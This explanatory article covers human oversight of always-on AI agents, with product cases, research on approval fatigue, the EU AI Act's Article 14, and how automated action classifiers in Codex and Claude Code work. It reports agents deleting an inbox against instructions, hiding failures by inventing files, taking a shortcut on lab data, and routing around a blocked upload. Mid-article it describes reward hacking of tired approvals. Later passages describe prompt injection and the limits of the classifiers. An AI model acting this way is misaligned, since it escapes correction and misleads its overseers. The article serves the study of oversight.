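# Human oversight of AI agents that run continuously

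## How overseeing an always-on agent differs from checking a model's answers

Human oversight of AI means supervising an AI system so that a person can notice and correct its mistakes. With the first chatbots, a person read each answer before using it. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, so it can carry out a task as well as write about it. During 2026 several developers offered agents that run day and night. The person overseeing such an agent may not see its work until hours after it takes effect, or may never see it. Somebody therefore has to decide who watches the agent, how quickly they can step in and which actions need their approval first.

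Suppose a purchasing manager at a small factory needs a supplier to deliver a week early. The manager asks a model for a draft email, reads it, spends perhaps a minute fixing a wrong part number, and sends it. Used this way, the model is an *episodic model*, meaning that it works only when asked and stops after its answer. The manager can therefore check each output before using it.

Now suppose the manager hands over the whole supplier mailbox for a week, with instructions to keep deliveries on schedule, answer routine questions and report anything odd. This job needs an *always-on agent*, which keeps goals, memory and access to tools over days or weeks and acts without waiting for a request. The manager becomes its *overseer*, the person responsible for noticing when the agent goes wrong and correcting it. OpenAI advised against a similar handover to an earlier agent that worked on request.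 Its help page *ChatGPT agent* told users to protect their data by avoiding open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything."

When a model writes a draft, a person can check it once it is finished. An agent that handles a mailbox continuously has no such endpoint, so someone has to plan when to check its work, and errors can build on each other in the meantime. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, cites former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat's point that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all twenty steps will be right only about 36% of the time. Better models get more steps right, but people also let them run for longer.

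The agent's emails also go out before the manager reads them. If the agent accepts a price rise on Tuesday morning and the manager finds the message that evening, the supplier may already be holding the factory to the new price. The manager could correct a draft by editing it, but to reverse the acceptance he or she has to call the supplier and may have to pay.

An always-on agent works partly from notes it stored earlier, and those notes can be wrong. For example, it might record that a supplier tolerates late changes because the supplier did so once. Every later email to that supplier may rely on that note, and each will look reasonable on its own. A manager who reads only the emails will not find the error, because it is in the agent's memory.

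If the week goes well, the factory will probably want a second agent for invoices and a third for freight, and the manager will have to divide the same attention among all three. The agents will do some of their work at three in the morning, when suppliers abroad are writing and nobody at the factory is awake. A few early users have dealt with this by never fully going off duty. Goldman retells a story from the investor Nikunj Kothari about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

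### The always-on products of 2026

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 and described them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The user gives it goals and defines what it may do alone. Users can also write their own rules for a dot, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

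OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, gives examples of what a dot does unprompted. A dot may catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It may also notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and read the shop's price-match policy without asking, but it starts a refund request only once the owner approves. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting dots start conversations by texting updates to some American subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In December, dots became able to sign in to websites with stored passwords, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. A separate purchasing feature still needs the user's approval.

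*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes several days of using a dot, OpenAI's always-on agent. The dot began with access to little beyond its own virtual computer and asked for each further tool when a task required it, at a pace Voorhees found natural. Two of its limitations matter for oversight. The search function did not cover the dot's conversation, so Voorhees had to scroll back through everything to find something from earlier in the day. OpenAI also allowed only one dot per person, though it planned to allow several later. Voorhees had already got around that limit by moving bigger projects into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and leaving the dot to manage them, which put one person in charge of an agent that was managing other work.

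Meta's personal agent, Muse, arrived before its rival Dots and can join Tailscale, a service that links a person's computers into a private network, as a member in its own right. Voorhees wanted the same for Dots, which could use only one Mac at a time and needed authorisation from each machine. Those restrictions are inconvenient, but they also limit how far a mistake can spread. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Few of them can have been trained to supervise automation.

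OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines. The project's documentation describes it as proactive and states that such an assistant "holds credentials, reads mail, and runs commands on real computers." Sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a sealed-off environment, is off by default, as are approvals for commands. Users can turn both on, but if they don't change the defaults, the agent can run commands without asking for approval. The memories it promotes to long-term storage have no expiry date.

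Enthusiasts value this freedom. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as saying he woke to find that his always-on agent had done eight hours of work, including three draft project plans and a travel booking. The booking presumably cost money, and he could only have approved it before he went to sleep.

### From ten steps to thousands

A year earlier, most builders let agents do much less before a person intervened. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents in this group who reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer, including 47% who said fewer than five.

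Teams kept the runs short deliberately. In 16 of the 20 interview cases the agent followed a workflow that people had set in advance, and only one team let an agent explore freely, inside a sandbox. Some agents could only recommend actions. At one company, engineers read the agent's proposed fix and carried it out themselves. Pan and colleagues warn that their sample probably overrepresents people in the researchers' professional networks, and that the percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is best read as a record of how careful teams worked in 2025.

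In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a Codex feature that hands most approvals to an *automated check*. An automated check is software, often another AI model, that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's action before it runs. *Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent or the check to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions now stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

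A snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI illustrates this. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, about one interruption every 14 actions. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases, which left 3 for a person, or about one interruption every 3,300 actions. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 survey, because a Codex action and a survey step are different units, and coding at an AI company is an unusually favourable setting. But both rates come from the same system, and the drop in interruptions changes the overseer's job. The person now sees only the few cases that auto-review sends up, rather than a steady sample of the agent's ordinary work.

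### The five stages of an intervention

To correct a running agent, a person has to notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do, and act. The *intervention latency* is the time from the start of the fault until the person's action takes effect.

In the supplier mailbox example, a new price list arrives at eleven on Friday night with prices per hundred parts. The agent reads them as prices per part and starts cancelling orders because they look far too expensive. If the manager first looks at eight on Monday morning, 57 hours will have passed before the first stage begins.

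Each stage can fail. The cancellations may be among three hundred routine messages, and the manager may never open one. The manager may see them but wrongly conclude that the supplier has run out of stock, and so respond sensibly to the wrong problem. A manager who does understand may hesitate because the warehouse relies on the same agent and nobody has said who may switch it off. A manager who decides to stop the agent may be on a train when the only stop control is on an office computer. Even if the manager presses stop, the last batch of cancellations may already have been sent, or the supplier may have sold the parts to someone else.

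An intervention succeeds only if all five stages succeed in sequence, so their chances of success multiply. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the intervention succeeds about 59% of the time. Making one stage perfect raises that only to about 66%. If any stage is certain to fail, so is the intervention. The total delay is the sum of the delays at each stage.

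This happened with a real inbox in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, wrote that her OpenClaw agents had deleted her entire inbox, ignoring an instruction to pause and ask for confirmation first. She had tried the set-up on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, but in the real one, by her account, the agent lost the original instruction. Her safeguard was a sentence in the agent's memory, so it disappeared along with the memory. Yue noticed the fault, understood it and knew she had to stop it, but to do so she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", as Goldman quotes her. Despite her expertise, she got as far as the fourth stage and did not save the inbox.

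### Before, during and after an action

An overseer can catch a bad action before, during or after it happens, and the five stages work differently in each case.

Approval happens before the agent acts. The agent sends an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to take one action, and waits. If a manager refuses a cancellation, it never happens, so there is nothing to undo. But the work stops until someone answers, which may take five hours if the prompt arrives at three in the morning.

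Watching means following the agent's log or screen while it works, ready to stop it. The agent doesn't wait for the overseer, so this suits an agent that can't pause. But the overseer must get through all five stages before the agent can do damage.

In an audit, the overseer works from records after the agent has acted, reconstructing what it did, repairing what can still be repaired and changing the instructions for next time. The overseer has more time to think but often much more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before naming two cities, and checking how they reached that answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

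A person can also set limits before the agent starts work. Passi and Singh call this steering, which includes budgets, restrictions on which files an agent can open, and guidance on how to do the task. If someone sets a rule on Sunday evening that the agent can't cancel any order worth more than $500, nobody has to be awake on Monday night to enforce it, but whoever sets the rules has to think of cancellations in advance.

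### What makes oversight meaningful

*Meaningful oversight* is oversight by someone who can see what matters, understand it, act in time and change the outcome. It is easy to appoint someone who cannot do this, like the manager on the train, who had the title, the responsibility and a stop button. A rough test is whether things would have gone differently without the overseer.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer has to meet. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, and suitable access to the relevant facts. The overseer also needs self-control, which exhaustion or distraction can take away, and intentions that fit the role. A manager whose bonus depends on how many emails the agent clears may meet the first three conditions and still approve bad emails.

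Drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh divide oversight differently, into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it behaves, and timely intervention when it fails. The first two together correspond roughly to the access to facts that Sterz and colleagues require. Separating them is useful for agents because a person can watch every line of a log without knowing which lines are dangerous.

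Passi and Singh mainly complain that builders put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes into control, and neglect the other two. A confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. But intervention depends on the rest, because a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Their list works better alongside the one from Sterz and colleagues, which adds the overseer's alertness and motives. An agent that runs all week puts a good deal of strain on that alertness.

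An overseer can lose these abilities without noticing. One way this happens is the *vigilance decrement*, a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The longer people keep watch, the more likely they are to miss rare signals or respond to them slowly. A manager who has been reading the agent's log since nine may miss a cancellation at eleven that they would have noticed at ten past nine.

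*Automation complacency* is when people check an automated system less because it has usually been right. For this reason, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next. A manager who has just returned from a two-week holiday can have full access to the mailbox but almost no situation awareness.

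### Why control rooms, railways and air traffic control are useful comparisons

People haven't supervised always-on agents long enough to produce much evidence, but operators in industrial control rooms, railway staff and air traffic controllers have done a similar job for decades. They look after processes that run around the clock and mostly run well, but where a rare fault can do serious damage. Investigators have analyzed their accidents, and psychologists have measured how long people in these jobs stay attentive and how fast they respond. This research is relevant to overseeing agents because human perception and memory work the same way in both kinds of job.

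The comparison is weaker for the machines themselves. A boiler follows known physics, and engineers can set an alarm at a pressure chosen in advance. A train stays on its track. An agent chooses how to reach its goal, so it can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand. Its faults also often look like competent work, as with the polite, correctly addressed email that cancels an order because of a misread price.

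The people doing the overseeing also differ. A controller trains for the post, works a fixed shift and then hands over to a colleague. Someone with a dot or a Muse usually has another job, no training in supervision and nobody to take the night shift. These differences make the agent overseer's task harder, so the older evidence applies only in part. If trained staff on a proper shift miss a fault, a purchasing manager with a mailbox agent will probably miss it too, but if they catch it, it is much less certain that the manager would.

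## Views that rely on a person's attention

The purchasing manager could keep control of the mailbox agent by approving its important emails before they go out, or by letting it send them, monitoring the log and stepping in when something looks wrong. Both arrangements depend on a person paying attention at the right moment. Each has serious defenders, who disagree about when that moment is and how much help the person needs.

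### The case for approving consequential steps

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release can't replace human judgement while an agent runs, because the agent chooses its own steps. They also want a person to verify an action before the agent takes a consequential path, because some mistakes are hard or impossible to undo.

They are just as critical of the way products ask for that approval today, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The manager has to get the parts delivered while also checking the agent that arranges it. To judge one approval prompt properly, he or she has to keep in mind what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what might follow from approving it. Because the prompts keep coming and most are harmless, the manager develops *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as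 a person answers many approval prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues explain this partly with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind and a slow, deliberate kind. People mostly use the fast kind for routine decisions, and they find it hard to switch in the middle of a task. A manager who has just approved forty harmless replies will probably approve a request to cancel an order just as quickly. The manager also sees the agent's recommendation before forming a view, and people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

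Expertise offers only limited protection. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that people who use agents for a long time lose some of their own knowledge of the work, which makes their later approvals less informed.

### How tired approvals could become training data

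Developers train models partly on human feedback, and they often judge a deployed agent by how many tasks it completes and how rarely users object. Suppose a tired manager approves a confidently worded plan without reading it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will make similar plans more common. The next plan will be easier to skim, so it will get less scrutiny, and the developer will record another success.

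In the price-list example, the agent could tell the manager that it wants to cancel fourteen orders because prices seem to have risen a hundredfold, which might be a mistake about units. Or it could say only that it will cancel fourteen overpriced orders. The first message would probably make the manager stop and check. The manager would approve the second faster, so a developer who looked only at approvals would prefer it.

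This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was supposed to track. Here the measure is the overseer's approval, which is less reliable when the overseer is tired. They add that an agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep its failures there, and they cite research in which agents hid failures by making up files or substituting sources.

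Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not measure it in any product. The loop also depends on developers training on approvals or tuning the product to get more of them, so a developer who did neither would break it. But users can't normally see whether a developer does either, and a high approval rate is easy to mistake for quality.

### Redesigning the work around the approval

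As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures, some for the developers who build agents and some for the organisations that use them. They do not think any single measure is enough.

Several of the measures slow the manager down at chosen moments. Before seeing the agent's recommendation, the manager might have to write down what they would do about the new price list. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later review. At a high-stakes step, the screen might prompt the manager to state the assumption behind the approval, or show several options instead of one. The manager could also choose whether to see the agent's suggestion. These measures take time, so they make sense only where a mistake would be serious.

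Other measures reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. The organisation sets out which actions the agent may take alone, and software checks anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a part number exists. The agent can also prepare a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch. Fourteen cancellations may each look plausible alone, but the manager would see from a single list that every price had gone up by a factor of a hundred. The agent has to hold the whole batch until somebody reads it, because a review after the emails are sent can only find mistakes that have already been made.

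Breaks, rotation and shifts deal with tiredness directly. People would stop after a set time, move between tasks, or alternate between working with the agent and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend spreading oversight of long-running work across several people so that each can rest, but a small factory with one purchasing manager can hardly do that.

Role separation means that the person who approves an action should not benefit from the approval. The purchasing manager would break this rule if the factory paid a bonus for early deliveries, since refusing the agent's emails would delay the deliveries. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets for output volume, give the job only to people with the expertise to judge the work, and train them to notice when their attention is slipping.

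The organisation could then monitor the overseer. Warning signs include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The organisation can also plant errors to test whether the reviewer still catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The measures are also easy to game, because a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can simply leave the window open longer.

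Some of the measures depend more than others on a tired person's attention. Someone can answer a question about assumptions by typing the same sentence every time, but a break at four o'clock, or a colleague with no stake in the delivery date, helps even when the first reviewer has stopped thinking. Mitchell and colleagues make this point, and it is the most persuasive part of their proposal. However, they draw the measures mainly from research on earlier technology and don't test the combination on people who supervise agents. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which gives a company selling agents a reason to leave the measures out.

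### Three objections to the approval view

People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a running plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and they cite reports of failing attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using language models. The difference between the tasks is a good argument, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The reports include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, and the people in the brain study were writing essays, not overseeing agents.

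Other critics think the problem is inadequate tools, and that better explanations and fuller logs will solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and batch review is itself a tool. But reading an explanation takes attention, and tired people have little to spare. The explanation can also be wrong, or can lead the overseer to trust the agent too much. No interface can make up for lost sleep or give the overseer the knowledge to judge a supplier contract.

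The most ambitious objection is that alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also expect failures to continue because different users want conflicting things. Training on human preferences won't fix the problem on its own if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues don't object to human feedback itself. They would accept such training as part of an oversight system if developers met a demanding condition, which is to audit approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people had reviewed the work.

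### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a fly laboratory

Passi also took part in the fieldwork behind *The Oversight Fallacy*. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions and then examines their outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching them continuously.

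In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had reached the result, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

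Checking the final numbers would not have revealed the mistake. To catch it, the team needed a record of the procedure and someone who knew why the individual flies mattered. With a different set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The agent's own explanation would have been a poor substitute for the record because, as Passi and Singh note, models' accounts of their reasoning are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

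In their example of monitoring, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The project's lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. Ryo then looked at a plot of the leg's speed, smoothed to remove noise, with the cutoff between stance and swing marked at 20 millimetres a second. The plot also marked when the fly was walking, since the labels are meaningless while it grooms itself or stands still.

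This let Ryo check a long calculation by looking at a few signals, but the same plot could hide an error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the plot still looks reasonable, so a person would have to suspect this particular fault to look for it. Ryo was also not supervising a live agent whose next action was seconds away, so the case is better evidence of what a good display should contain than of whether people can keep up with one.

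Steering involved deciding how much to tell the agent before it started. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the required form of output, and left it to guess at the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for handling the data. It took more work to write, and the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. To Ryo's surprise, it used more text with the maximal prompt, and so cost more to run.

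A purchasing manager has no reason to worry about cheating and can give the agent as much help as possible. But to foresee every detail worth including, such as that some suppliers quote prices per hundred units, the manager would have to do much of the work they wanted to delegate.

Overseeing an agent was also unusually easy in the laboratory, because the scientists had chosen the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be, and could rerun an agent that failed. Nobody outside was acting on the results in the meantime. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. They also want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its passwords or demand a rerun, and to give those people time for the job. Otherwise the overseer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone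 who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### The case for watching and interrupting

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, holds instead that an overseer must be able to intervene when it matters but doesn't have to approve every action. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. An overseer who lets the agent run can save their attention for the points where the work is going wrong, and may get better at recognising those points with practice.

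The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

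Interruptions became more common over the same range of experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when it needs redirecting.

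The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic analysed, Claude was offering a choice between approaches, and in 11% seeking approval or confirmation. These stops mean the overseer doesn't have to notice every problem alone. But this works only when the model recognises its own uncertainty, so an agent that confidently reads prices per hundred as prices per part would not stop to ask.

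Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. It argues that such a requirement would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It also wants developers to provide trustworthy information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

### What more interruptions can and cannot show

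Experienced users' interruptions became more frequent, so at least some of these users had not simply switched on automatic approval and stopped paying attention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires understanding the work well enough to see what it lacks.

The size of the change is debatable. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading over the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Some interruptions had little to do with safety. Of all interruptions, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had already received enough help. If the 32% share for context and corrections also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to give Claude context or correct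 it in about 3 turns out of 100.

There are other possible explanations for the rise. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching. Under the default settings, a beginner who dislikes what Claude is about to do can refuse at the approval prompt, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt, so the same correction may appear in the interruption figures only for the second person. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been more attentive from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

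Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, since the measures and the groups differ. But a count of interventions isn't enough to tell whether supervision is getting better. Someone would also have to know how many faults there were and how many of those the users missed.

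The figures are less encouraging for agents that customers built themselves, where Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may attract experienced users who supervise in other ways, but these tasks may also be harder to supervise.

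Applying the results to always-on agents requires even more caution. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile peaked at only about 45 minutes, in early January. Most of these users were presumably at their computers expecting an answer, whereas nobody is there to interrupt the mailbox agent at night. Software is also unusually easy to check because a developer can run the code before releasing it, while the manager can't test a cancellation before sending it to a supplier.

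Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues don't want a person to approve every action. They differ over how to interpret a user's decision to turn on automatic approval. Anthropic sees it mostly as a skilled person choosing a better way to supervise. On Mitchell and colleagues' account, the same person may be worn out by prompts and glad to stop getting them. The doubling from 20% to 40% is consistent with both interpretations.

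One compromise would be to let the agent run and require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, few enough that a person could plausibly review each one with care. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Such actions are rare for a coding agent but make up most of the work of an agent that runs a mailbox, so for that agent this rule would bring back nearly all of the approval prompts.

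### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The article probably wouldn't cover an agent that only chases late deliveries, but it probably would if the factory used the same agent to screen job applicants.

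The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires designers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can build the oversight measures in, specify measures for the deployer that uses the system, or do both.

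The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
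- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last of these requires more than a stop button. If the mailbox agent halts after cancelling the old orders but before placing the new ones, the factory has no parts on the way. The designer of an agent that works across several systems has to decide what a safe state would be and make sure the agent can reach it from any point in its work.

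Article 14 permits both approval and monitoring. It doesn't require a prompt before each action or establish that watching a log is enough. Its emphasis on monitoring and interruption suits Anthropic's approach, while the duty to match oversight to risk leaves room for approval at dangerous steps. A product that offered only approval prompts would have trouble meeting the requirements on monitoring and stopping. A product that let people watch its actions but not override them would also have trouble complying.

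The article requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

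According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Oversight is one of the conditions that a high-risk system must meet. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 is open to that criticism because it requires providers to enable people to stay aware of automation bias but doesn't specify a number of prompts per hour or a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

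As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Commission can also limit the requirement for some of these products if their own safety laws give equivalent protection.

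The European Union will apply the rules to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a recruitment agent to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Developers replace the models inside their agents every few months, so an agent's exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

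## Views that rely on automated checks or limits on authority

Approval and monitoring both fail when the purchasing manager is asleep or has stopped reading carefully. Two other views rely less on the manager's attention. One is that software should check every action, while people write the rules and handle the exceptions. The other is that an agent should have so little authority that its mistakes can't do much damage even if nobody notices them. Developers usually combine the two approaches, though each protects against different failures.

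### The case for checking every action with software

One argument for these views is that a looser system people leave on protects them better than a strict one they switch off. When approval prompts get in their way, some people approve without reading. Others, according to Trębacz and colleagues, turn the limits off or write standing permissions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. One configuration file gave standing permission to a command that starts a second Codex agent with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

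An automated check applies the same rules to the five-hundredth action as to the first, at any hour. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Separating the reviewer from the agent also makes the policy easier to test, because a company can change a rule and run the new version over thousands of old actions, too many for a manager to review again.

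On this view, people keep the work that needs their judgement. They decide in advance what the agent may do and handle the few cases that the rules don't settle.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is Anthropic's version of this idea. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too.

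Many actions in Claude Code's auto mode skip the automated check, which is done by a model that Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can always read and search files, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project it is working on, since the developer can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. The classifier checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A user's own standing permissions still apply, except for very broad ones such as "allow anything in Python".

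The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it can't mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. Anthropic also removes whatever the agent has read, such as web pages and files, because attackers can hide instructions there, which is called prompt injection. A separate probe scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning for the agent if the material looks like an attempt to take control of it.

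Without the agent's commentary and the material the agent has read, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented a detail the user never mentioned, such as the name "abc123" in a command to cancel a computing job. Anthropic tried giving it both kinds of information, but the classifier then performed worse on cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only the commands, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

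The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the same information and clears most of the false alarms. Both passes evaluate what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script.

The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is harder. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to fix anything. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have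 meant only the copies on their own machine.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (such as by turning off logging), trusting unfamiliar code, searching for passwords, and skipping the review that protects shared systems. Users can add rules and exceptions. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository in which the agent is working as trusted, but users can list other servers and services they trust.

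A clear instruction from the user can make an action acceptable under most of these rules, but not under hard denials. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials. The classifier also checks whether the destination is public or private, since an upload that is routine to a private destination may be a leak if sent to a public one.

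When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block, which it often can. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in the background and can't ask anyone, the process ends.

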